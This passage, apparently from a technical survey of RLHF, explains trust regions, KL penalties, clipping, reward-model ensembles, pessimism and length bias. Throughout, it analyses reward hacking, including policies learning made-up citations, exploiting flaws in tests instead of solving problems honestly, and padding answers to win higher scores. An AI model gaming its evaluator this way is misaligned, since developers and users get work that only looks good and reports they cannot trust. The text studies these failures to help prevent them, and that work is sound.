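gain in average score ≥ L(new) − C · max KL(old ‖ new), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

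Here ε is the largest absolute value of the advantage, γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over all situations. L correctly accounts for the first token on which the two policies differ, but not for later differences. An error therefore arises only when the policies differ on at least two tokens, so the error grows with the square of the probability that they differ on a token.

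A policy that improves the right-hand side at every round can never get worse. But the guarantee allows only tiny steps. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 39,600, so a predicted gain of 0.1 justifies a KL divergence of at most 0.0000025 nats. The practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and maximizes L subject to a cap on the *average* KL divergence. The cap was 0.01 nats in the robot simulations. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the guarantee for language models with checkable rewards and notes that it holds for either direction of KL divergence.

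### The clipped ratio in PPO and GRPO

TRPO is complicated to implement. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced its constraint with a simpler device. Let w be a token's new probability divided by its old one. For each token, PPO maximizes

min( w · advantage, clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) · advantage ),

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. If a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability by more than 20 percent earns nothing further. If it has a negative advantage, neither does cutting its probability by more than 20 percent.

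On seven simulated robot tasks, clipping at 20 percent gave an average score of 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. With no limit, the average was −0.39, because the trained policy scored far below the random policy on one task.

Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio past the limit, but an update aimed at other tokens can still push it past. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region.

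*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which keeps the clip but estimates advantages differently. It samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The original objective also includes a KL penalty toward the reference policy, with β = 0.04, so it limits distance from both the policy that generated the batch and the reference policy.

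Clipping has no effect when the algorithm makes only one update per batch, as in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, because every ratio equals 1 at the moment of the update. The learning rate then largely determines the size of the step.

### What a trust region protects

A trust region keeps the predicted gain from each update close to the actual gain, but both are gains in the evaluator's score. If the evaluator overrates made-up citations, a trust region that works as intended helps training make them steadily more common. The policy generates new responses after each round, which keeps the estimates of the gain accurate, but the same evaluator scores those responses.

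KL limits can also keep a policy in the region where a learned model is valid. A 2014 robotics method by Levine and Abbeel used a KL constraint this way, for a learned model of the robot's physics. Schulman and colleagues contrast that method with TRPO, which had no learned model of this kind. In RLHF, a penalty toward the reference policy plays much the same role as Levine and Abbeel's constraint, but for a learned reward model.

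A KL penalty can limit either each update or total drift from the initial policy, depending on which policy it measures from. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO runs that started from scratch and so had no reference model. These runs penalized KL divergence from the policy that had generated the batch, to keep training close to the data used to estimate advantages. Without the penalty, errors increased during training when reward came only at the end of a task.

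Clipping also resembles the cap in best-of-n sampling, which makes no response more than n times as likely, but the clipping limit resets each round. Suppose a single token determines whether an answer contains made-up citations, and its probability starts at 0.001. If that probability rises by 20 percent per round, it reaches 0.49 after 34 rounds without exceeding the limit in any round.

The *DAPO* (2025) training recipe, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that rare tokens can become common faster. Under the lower limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 is effectively unrestricted. In the paper's runs, the higher limit kept responses more varied. With a faulty evaluator, it would also let the made-up citations become common in about 25 rounds instead of 34.

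### How small updates add up

For small changes to a model's parameters, KL divergence is approximately a squared length:

KL ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ,

where Δ is the change in the parameters and F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to them. The square root of KL divergence therefore behaves like ordinary distance. Along a straight path, the distances add. When the steps are at right angles to one another, as random steps in a space with billions of dimensions nearly are, the *squared* distances add instead.

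Take 100 updates of 0.001 nats each. The total KL divergence is about

100 · 0.001 = 0.1 nats if the directions are random, and

(100 · √0.001)² = 100² · 0.001 = 10 nats if they all agree.

A limit on each update thus leaves the total drift uncertain by a factor of 100, and the factor grows with the number of updates. Real training lies between the two extremes, but a little agreement among the steps' directions is enough to produce a large total. The middle column below is for the case where a tenth of each step's length lies in a direction common to all the steps and the rest is random.

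| Updates of 0.001 nats | Random directions | One tenth in common | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 nats | 0.2 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 nat | 11 nats | 1,000 nats |

These figures assume that F stays roughly constant. It won't over a long run, so the largest figure should not be taken literally. The calculation is exact for a policy whose outputs follow a bell curve of fixed width. For such a policy, 100 updates in the same direction move the center by 4.5 standard deviations, to a point that only about four in a million of the initial policy's outputs exceed. The amplification factor from the earlier error bound is 1.001 for any single update and about 22,000 for all 100 together.

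A fixed evaluator rewards the same features in every round, so the steps push the policy in the same direction. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Training without a reference

Many recipes for training reasoning models have kept the clip on each update but dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference model. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point. Its reward came from comparing answers with known solutions, so there was no learned reward model that drift could make unreliable. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 50 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30 percent for plain GRPO. The paper attributes that gain to other changes, added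 one at a time, and doesn't separately test removing the penalty.

Other teams soon dropped the penalty too, though not always for the same reason. *UloRL* (2025) followed *DAPO*, while *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omitted it for simplicity and to save memory, since computing it requires a second model.

*Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training describes the same trend in 2026 among models that use tools. GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, were trained without the penalty. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, so they removed it.

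Research now focuses on the gap between the policy being trained and the one that generated the data. The two can differ even before an update, because generation and training often run on separate software, and because a long task may begin under one version of the policy and end under another. In the TMax runs, instability grew when tasks went past 10 turns and was absent below 5. Newer methods ignore tokens whose probabilities under the two policies differ too much. This makes the trust region more reliable but does not limit cumulative drift from the initial policy.

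### Resetting the reference

A compromise is to keep the penalty but move the reference periodically. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. The KL penalty had a tiny coefficient (β = 0.0001), but as training went on it could still come to dominate the objective and shrink the updates. When progress stalled or validation scores fell, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer. Scores then improved again, and one reset restored coding performance after a sharp drop. It is hard to tell how much the new reference contributed, because each reset also restarted the optimizer and some runs changed the data or the reward.

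Every reset of the reference policy also sets the measured KL divergence back to zero. Suppose developers use the earlier evaluator, which overrates made-up citations by one point, and set β = 1. If they train to the optimum, make the result the new reference, and repeat, each round multiplies the odds of made-up citations by e.

| Round | Share with made-up citations | KL from the latest reference | KL from the initial policy |
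|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.001 nats | 0.001 nats |
| 4 | 5% | 0.02 nats | 0.16 nats |
| 7 | 52% | 0.12 nats | 2.9 nats |
| 10 | 96% | 0.03 nats | 6.4 nats |

A developer who watched only the divergence from the latest reference would never see it exceed 0.12 nats. By the tenth round that divergence is falling, even though the policy is nearly ruined. Also logging the divergence from the initial policy would reveal the drift, but it requires keeping a copy of that policy.

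Resetting the reference policy is easier to justify when the evaluator is retrained too. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that first retrains the reward model on the current policy's outputs, mixed with 10 percent older data, and then makes the current policy the reference. The new reference is then close to data the reward model has recently learned from. Resetting the reference without retraining the evaluator lets the policy move further from the validation distribution each time.

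### A fixed reference for repeated tasks

Agents often train on a small set of tasks, because each task needs a working environment and a way to check the result. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate everyday apps. The model attempted every task 32 times at each of 90 training steps. They penalized KL divergence from the original model throughout, with β = 0.0001.

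Runs with and without the penalty looked almost identical for the first half of training. After about step 70, the unpenalized policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, collapsed to 0.038, compared with 0.217 for the penalized policy. Its score on development tasks stalled at 81.6 percent, while the penalized policy reached 87.3 percent. Removing the penalty lowered the score on the main test by 7.0 percentage points.

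Pu and colleagues attribute the difference from recipes like *DAPO* to the supply of tasks, since a model that sees mostly new problems has little opportunity to narrow its behavior around a few of them. That is plausible, but the evidence is one run per variant. Splitting each batch into two updates, so that the second used data from a slightly older policy, led to a larger loss, of 17.4 points. This suggests that stale data did more harm than the missing reference, though splitting the batches also doubled the number of updates.

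The reference policy seems to have preserved variety here rather than the evaluator's accuracy. AppWorld's tests check whether the agent completed the task, and a penalty this small could hardly restrain an exploit. Under the KL-penalized objective, making up citations every time would add 6.9 nats of divergence, a penalty of 0.0007 points at β = 0.0001, while raising the reward by a full point.

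### Drift that response KL does not measure

KL divergence in RLHF usually compares the probabilities of responses to given prompts. A language model also assigns a probability to the prompt itself, and training on responses changes that probability because the same parameters produce both. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, measured both divergences while training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,500 mathematics problems. With GRPO and an ordinary KL penalty, response divergence stayed nearly flat and averaged 0.06, while prompt divergence climbed steadily and averaged 0.97.

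The researchers describe this as drift in the model's "query distribution". The problems in the training set and what users ask did not change. This drift is therefore separate from the prompt mismatch in Tang and colleagues' error bound, and either can occur without the other.

Zhou and colleagues then moved the penalty from responses to prompts. Prompt divergence fell to 0.004, while response divergence rose only to 0.10. On a standard set of 500 problems, average accuracy at low to moderate sampling randomness rose from 68.8 to 80.9 percent. Response KL can evidently stay flat while the model changes substantially elsewhere, and limiting that change can help. The results cover only mathematics and one model family. Zhou and colleagues also report that training failed to converge without a KL penalty. GRPO also got worse without one in the *Target Policy Optimization* experiments, but *DAPO*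 trained successfully without one, so the need for a penalty seems to depend on the setup.

They report that GRPO's test accuracy fell from about 75 to 58 percent late in training while training accuracy stayed high, and they interpret the fall as reward hacking. The same kind of answer check produced both figures, so the fall looks more like overfitting to the training problems or their sampling conditions than a fault in the evaluator.

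### Why drift can stay small without a penalty

A policy can stay close to the initial policy even without the penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks, using language models and robot controllers. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. According to Lambert, this divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, and the advantage of reinforcement learning came entirely from training on the model's own outputs.

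A pass/fail example shows why a model's own outputs would keep it close. Take again the reference policy whose programs pass their tests 40 percent of the time. For any policy that always passes,

KL(policy ‖ reference) = log(1/0.4) + KL(policy ‖ passing),

where "passing" is the reference policy restricted to programs that pass. The 0.92 nats found earlier is therefore the smallest possible divergence, for a policy that keeps the passing programs in their original proportions. Reinforcement learning tends toward this policy because it samples programs from the model and reinforces those that pass, so common solutions get more reinforcement than rare ones. Supervised fine-tuning imitates programs from elsewhere, which the model might almost never have written.

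Shenfeld and colleagues describe a preference among solutions to a task, so their finding implies little about drift when the task has no end point. Once every program passes, a pass/fail reward no longer pushes the policy to change. A learned reward model nearly always scores some other response higher, so training continues toward that response. Lambert shows one run with checkable rewards and no KL penalty in which KL divergence rose and then wandered, unlike the accelerating growth in Gao and colleagues' runs against reward models. The experiments differed in many other ways, but the contrast is in the expected direction.

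The nearest policy that maximizes reward can also be the wrong one. Suppose that on a hard problem the reference policy finds an honest solution once in a thousand attempts and exploits a flaw in the tests once in twenty. The closest policy that always passes the tests is 3.0 nats from the reference and uses the exploit 98 percent of the time. A policy that always solves the problem honestly is at least 6.9 nats away, so a bias toward small KL divergence favors the exploit.

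## Pessimism: lowering the score where the evaluator is uncertain

A KL penalty charges as much for a rare honest solution as for an equally rare exploit. *Pessimism* charges for uncertainty instead. Developers estimate how unsure the evaluator is about each response, subtract a multiple of that estimate from the score, and optimize the result:

pessimistic score(y) = r(y) − λ · u(y),

where r(y) is the proxy reward, u(y) is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the degree of caution. If true reward rarely falls below this value, statisticians call it a *lower confidence bound*. The policy can then move a long way toward responses the evaluator knows well, but has little reason to move toward those it doesn't.

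Suppose a reference policy gives three kinds of answer. Most are brief. A few show their working, and the reward model's training data includes many such answers from other models. The rest are tables, which are rare in that data, so the reward model's high score for them could easily be wrong by a point. The last two columns use a KL penalty with β = 0.1, first on the ordinary scores and then on the pessimistic ones with λ = 1.

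| Answer | Reference share | Score | Uncertainty | Pessimistic score | Share, KL alone | Share, KL and pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 90% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Worked | 1% | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5% | 98.8% |
| Table | 9% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 98.5% | 0.8% |

No value of β would make the KL penalty alone favor worked answers over tables, because tables have both the higher score and the higher reference probability. Raising β only brings back the brief answers. However, if the tables really are worth 2.2 points, the pessimistic policy loses 0.2 points by avoiding them.

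### Why the plain estimate can fail

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that pessimism can succeed where an ordinary reward model fails. They assume that true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. If n comparisons cover the best policy's responses well, the pessimistic policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly as √(d/n). Under the same condition, there are problems in which choosing the response with the highest ordinary reward estimate leaves an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however large n is.

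Suppose people have compared two responses thousands of times, and a third only once, against the best response. The third is two points worse than the best but has a 12 percent chance of winning that comparison, and if it wins, the best-fitting reward model ranks it first. The expected loss from choosing the top-ranked response is therefore 0.24 points, and further comparisons of the other two responses do not reduce it. A pessimistic estimate subtracts a large margin from a response with only one comparison, so a lucky win does little harm. The pessimistic method needs good data on one good policy, rather than on everything that might look good by chance, as the plain estimate does.

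In this setting the right margin can be calculated from a formula, but no such formula exists for a neural reward model, so developers have to estimate its uncertainty some other way.

### Disagreement among reward models

The most common approach is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and measure how much their scores differ. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose five reward models score the table from the example at 3.7, 2.7, 2.2, 1.7 and 0.7. The mean is 2.2, the minimum is 0.7, and the mean minus half the variance is 1.7. If their scores for the worked answer all lie between 1.85 and 2.15, the worked answer ranks above the table under the minimum and the variance penalty, but below it under the mean.

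The five reward models in each ensemble trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the scoring layer's initial weights and the order of the data. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the training comparisons, which covered 46,000 prompts. In some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles raised final true reward by about 30 percent over the average single model with clean labels, and by up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. Averaging the members' scores led to overoptimization only when the labels were noisy, and neither cautious rule led to it in either case.

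Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of the penalty needed with a single reward model, prevented it without noticeably lowering true reward. Pessimism and a distance limit therefore worked better together than either did alone. *GARDO* (2025) combines them differently for image generators, applying the KL penalty selectively according to uncertainty.

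The three rules turn out to be versions of one formula. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of scores for a response with a worse one, at a price of β per nat of KL divergence between the two. The worst case for the response is

−β · log E[e^(−r/β)],

where the average is over the believed distribution. As β grows, this approaches the mean, and as β shrinks, it approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

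The normal version can be badly wrong for a real ensemble. For the five scores above, it and the exact formula both give about 1.7 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.86, but the normal version gives −2.8, far below any member's score. A variance estimated from only five models is also imprecise, with a typical relative error of about 71 percent.

Hahami and colleagues also show that accounting for uncertainty can raise the score. When they extend Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of the KL penalty to an uncertain reward, both minus signs in the formula become plus signs, and the table's score at β = 1 becomes about 2.7. Developers therefore have to choose pessimism deliberately, as protection against errors that the policy will learn to exploit.

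### When all the reward models are wrong together

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members make different errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much the members' errors differ. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Their accuracies on held-out comparisons were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

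Optimization exposed the differences. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best-of-16 response more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful dialogue. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more, and so gave less warning. Ensembles that varied the pretraining worked better as a result. On summaries, with the largest reward models and best-of-n sampling, responses chosen by the ensemble mean beat the starting policy's this often, according to a still larger reward model:

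| Evaluator | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

Cautious ways of combining the scores added little. Taking the mean usually performed best or close to it, and taking the minimum performed worse than the alternatives. This conflicts less with Coste and colleagues' results than it seems, since the mean also performed well in their best-of-n runs when the labels were clean.

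Members of even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. In the dialogue data, lists made up about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, they made up roughly 50 percent of the model's responses. Models trained for factual summaries learned to leave out numbers, and every ensemble member rewarded them for it. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it far from the training data. All the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction there, in which case they don't disagree and a pessimistic rule doesn't lower the score.

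Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. If J evaluators have errors with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² · [1/J + (1 − 1/J) · ρ].

Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above two. In one of the paper's audits, four real reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

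They also prove that an ensemble's scores cannot reveal an error common to all its members. If every reward model overrates made-up citations by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if made-up citations really were one point better. Only evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a known correct answer, can distinguish the two cases.

Limiting the ensemble's error with outside evidence can take a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab designed a test that uses two independent measures of quality to put an upper limit on this error under best-of-n. They tried it on grade-school math problems with 80 certification prompts, but the limit was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs of responses.

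In the same setting they compared six ways of using five evaluators to choose among 32 answers. None did reliably better than taking the plain mean of the evaluators' scores. The mean chose a correct answer on 10.0 percent of the test problems, while the minimum and a rule that penalized disagreement each did so on 10.8 percent. The test could have missed a modest benefit because it had only 120 problems and the model writing the answers was right just 3 percent of the time.

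### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Ensembles also take more compute, because developers have to train and run several models. For this reason, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for estimating uncertainty from one reward model.

One way is to use the reward model's internal features, the list of numbers h from which its last layer computes a score. If Σ is the covariance matrix of these features over familiar responses, and m is their average, the uncertainty of a new response is

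u = √((h − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m)).

This measures distance in standard deviations, so moving one unit along a feature whose standard deviation is 1 adds one unit of uncertainty, while the same move along a feature whose standard deviation is 0.1 adds ten. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty of this kind, using responses from the supervised model as the familiar data.

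A second approach replaces the reward model's single score with a distribution. Bayesian methods keep a range of plausible weights for the last layer, which yields a mean and a variance for each response in one pass. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work that used Bayesian reward models to reduce overoptimization in best-of-n. Other designs learn quantiles of the reward and optimize a low one, or train the reward model to output a distribution directly, as *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) does. All of these methods depend on the features the reward model has learned. If those features do not distinguish a real citation from an invented one, the two get the same mean and variance.

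In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) borrow a technique from research on exploration and train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. Where the prediction is poor, the response is probably unusual, so they subtract the prediction error from the score. They trained the network on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to grade-school math problems (GSM8K), then tested the method on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. The table gives peak accuracy, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

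| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty clearly limits the decline. But on the two harder benchmarks, the method did best when it ignored the reward model's score and chose the most typical-looking answer. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model preferred a wordy wrong answer that ignored the required format, and the penalty moved that answer almost to the bottom of the ranking. Choosing typical, well-formatted answers is a good strategy on tests like these, so the results are weaker evidence that the penalty locates the reward model's errors. The responses treated as familiar also came from the policy being sampled, as a stand-in for the reward model's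 training data. When the two differ, as they do for many borrowed reward models, the penalty measures distance from the policy's responses instead of from the reward model's training data.

Larger predictors matched the reward model's features about twice as closely but gave lower final accuracy, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well, which made those responses harder to detect.

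### InferenceTimePessimism

InferenceTimePessimism, which Huang and colleagues proposed in place of best-of-n, has separate settings for how widely it searches and how heavily it relies on the scores. It draws N responses and finds the cutoff c for which the weights

w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − c)/β)

average 1. It then goes through a set of responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

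Suppose one response in ten scores 1.0, four in ten score 0.6 and the other half score 0.2. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.48 and the weights are 5.2, 1.2 and 0. The method returns a top-scoring response 52 percent of the time and one that scores 0.6 the other 48 percent. Drawing more responses brings the output closer to these proportions, whereas best-of-n with many responses would return a top-scoring one almost every time.

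These weights give the best policy under a chi-squared penalty, so the method has the same form of guarantee as χPO. The β that gives the best guarantee depends on the coverage measure C and the evaluator's root-mean-square error. If these are 100 and 0.05, this β is about 0.005, and the method needs roughly 200 draws, ignoring constants and logarithms. Developers rarely know either quantity, so they usually have to tune β.

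The experiments used N = 8,192 and the best β for each case. The table gives the relative change in accuracy from the starting model for the smallest and largest of four reward models.

| Starting model and benchmark | Smallest, best-of-n | Smallest, pessimism | Largest, best-of-n | Largest, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3.3% | +3.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |
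| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20.1% | +10.3% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

Pessimism turned three clear losses into gains with the smallest reward model, but gave up part of the improvement for Mistral-7B with the largest. Many of the differences across the full set of experiments were not statistically significant, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n did about as well. The main advantage of pessimism is that a developer can draw more responses without knowing where accuracy would start to fall. In the experiments, accuracy essentially never fell as the number of responses grew. The theorem's guarantee is slightly weaker, since it allows accuracy to decline from an early peak reached by chance, though not below the guaranteed level.

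InferenceTimePessimism uses only scores and the reference policy to protect against the worst errors consistent with a given average error. Despite its name, it does not estimate the uncertainty of individual responses. In the opening example, it would return the doubtful table 92 percent of the time at β = 0.1. Yu and colleagues, however, criticize it as too conservative because it penalizes every unusual response alike, including those the evaluator scores correctly.

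### Optimizing against the uncertainty estimate

Penalties on individual responses can be more selective, but only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the errors are large. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that some function of the uncertainty limits the size of the reward error. Eisenstein and colleagues provide some support for this assumption. They found that disagreement among their reward models tended to grow as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

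That evidence comes from policies not trained to avoid disagreement. A policy trained on pessimistic scores raises its reward by finding responses with too high a score and too low an uncertainty. Suppose 99 percent of responses are good, with a score of 1.5 and an uncertainty of 0.1. The other 1 percent are worthless but score 2. The ensemble's members disagree about most of them, which gives these responses an uncertainty of 2, but for one in a hundred the members agree by accident and the uncertainty is 0.1. With λ = 1, the pessimistic score is 1.4 for the good responses, 0 for most of the worthless ones, and 1.9 for the worthless ones on which the members agree.

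Best-of-100 with the ordinary scores returns a worthless response 63 percent of the time. Pessimism cuts this to 1 percent. But at n = 10,000 the rate with pessimism is back to 63 percent, because the sample usually contains one of the rare responses that the whole ensemble scores too highly. Under a KL penalty, the protection runs out sooner. Worthless responses make up half of the optimal policy's output when β falls to 0.109 with ordinary scores and to 0.054 with pessimistic ones, so halving β cancels the benefit.

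Pessimism at one stage of training may not prevent reward hacking at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on stored data led to more reward hacking when reasoning models later continued training online. The online stage maximized the ensemble's mean score, and the policy quickly found responses that some members wrongly scored highly but others did not. Disagreement was high for those responses, so a penalty on disagreement could have lowered their scores, but the online objective did not include one.

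## Growth in response length as a departure from the validated data

Length is the easiest kind of drift to measure, because it only requires counting the tokens in the policy's responses and in the responses that raters compared. KL divergence and uncertainty estimates take extra computation and don't show what has changed about the responses. Policies trained on human preferences usually write longer responses than the model they started from, and sometimes much longer ones than the raters saw.

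### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

People choose the longer of two answers somewhat more often than the shorter one, sometimes for good reason, since a longer answer can contain more information. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets. Always picking the longer response agrees with the recorded preference 55.7 percent of the time in WebGPT, which contains human ratings of answers to general questions; 59.6 percent in Stack, which contains technical answers ranked by users' votes; and 63.1 percent in RLCD, which contains dialogue that a model wrote to be either helpful or unhelpful.

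The reward models trained on this data relied on length much more heavily. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. To see why, Singhal and colleagues followed individual comparisons through training. In most pairs, the two responses' scores stayed nearly equal. When the scores came to differ strongly, the longer response usually scored higher, including in the great majority of cases where the model strongly favored the wrong response. Length is easy to learn, and apparently much easier than the other qualities that make an answer good.

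The comparisons also don't show where the benefit of length ends. If raters only saw answers of 100 to 300 tokens, no pair in the data shows that 1,000 padded tokens are worse than 300 useful ones, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured the growth in length in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In a dataset of summaries, the preferred ones averaged 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2. Models trained on such data with DPO wrote answers about twice as long, and their average summary was 2.7 standard deviations longer than the average preferred one.

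### How much of the reward gain is length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on each dataset. To separate the effect of length from other effects on reward, they grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. Any gain within a group comes almost entirely from something other than length.

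| Dataset | Average tokens, before → after | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few responses from before training were similar in length to those from after it. Tripling the KL penalty made the lengths overlap more, and the share not due to length rose to 15 percent, which is still small. Stack responses started near the length limit, so they had little room to grow.

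The researchers then discarded the reward model and trained with a reward that depended only on length,

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

which is highest at a target length L. They also tried simply picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model. The table shows how often simulated annotators preferred each method's responses to the starting model's, with average length in parentheses.

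| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

By this measure, the learned reward model was barely better than a token counter. But the annotators rewarded more than length. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight responses was longer than the response from the policy trained for length, yet it won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy learned to write more descriptive answers instead. If so, much of the improvement people credit to the reward model may come from the reference policy.

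### Length and measured KL divergence

KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so longer answers tend to be further from the reference. At 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token answer is 2 nats from the reference and a 230-token answer is 4.6. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) points out that a penalty on the sum has an effective strength of β times the length, which can favor short answers for no good reason. It recommends averaging over tokens instead.

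Averaging divergence over tokens creates a different problem, because padding can lower the average while the total rises. Suppose a 100-token answer has a divergence of 4 nats, or 0.04 per token, and the policy learns to add 130 tokens of padding at 0.01 nats each. The total rises to 5.3 nats, but the average falls to 0.023. A developer watching the average would think the policy was returning to the reference, and a penalty on the average would reward the padding.

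Even the full sum may change little when length changes a lot. Suppose the reference policy stops after each paragraph with probability one half, so its answers average two paragraphs. A policy that never stops before the fifth paragraph, and otherwise writes exactly as the reference would, averages six. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 4 · log(2) ≈ 2.8 nats, because the reference also continues half the time. At β = 0.1, the penalty for tripling the length is 0.28 points.

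Experiments show that KL divergence and response length are only loosely connected. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, average length fell from 230 to 120 tokens on WebGPT but rose from 94 to 97 on RLCD. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between KL divergence and length. When they added a direct length penalty to DPO and weakened the KL penalty, answers were as short as those from a strong KL penalty alone. The resulting policies were further from the reference policy, but GPT-4 preferred their answers more often, with gains in win rate of close to 20 percent on dialogue and 15 percent on summaries.

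Park and colleagues also examined the reward implied by a DPO policy, β · log(π/reference). It had little or no correlation with length on the stored responses, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of its variation on the policy's own responses. The researchers interpreted this as a bias that appears only outside the validated region, though some of it probably follows from how the reward is calculated. On a policy's own responses, the log-ratio averages to the KL divergence, which adds up over tokens, so longer responses would tend to score higher even if the policy did not favor longer responses.

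Rafailov and colleagues ran the same regression on models of three sizes. Length explained more of the implied reward in smaller models and in policies that stayed closer to the reference. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference, relies on the simplest feature. If so, a tight KL limit would reduce the total change but increase the share of it due to length.

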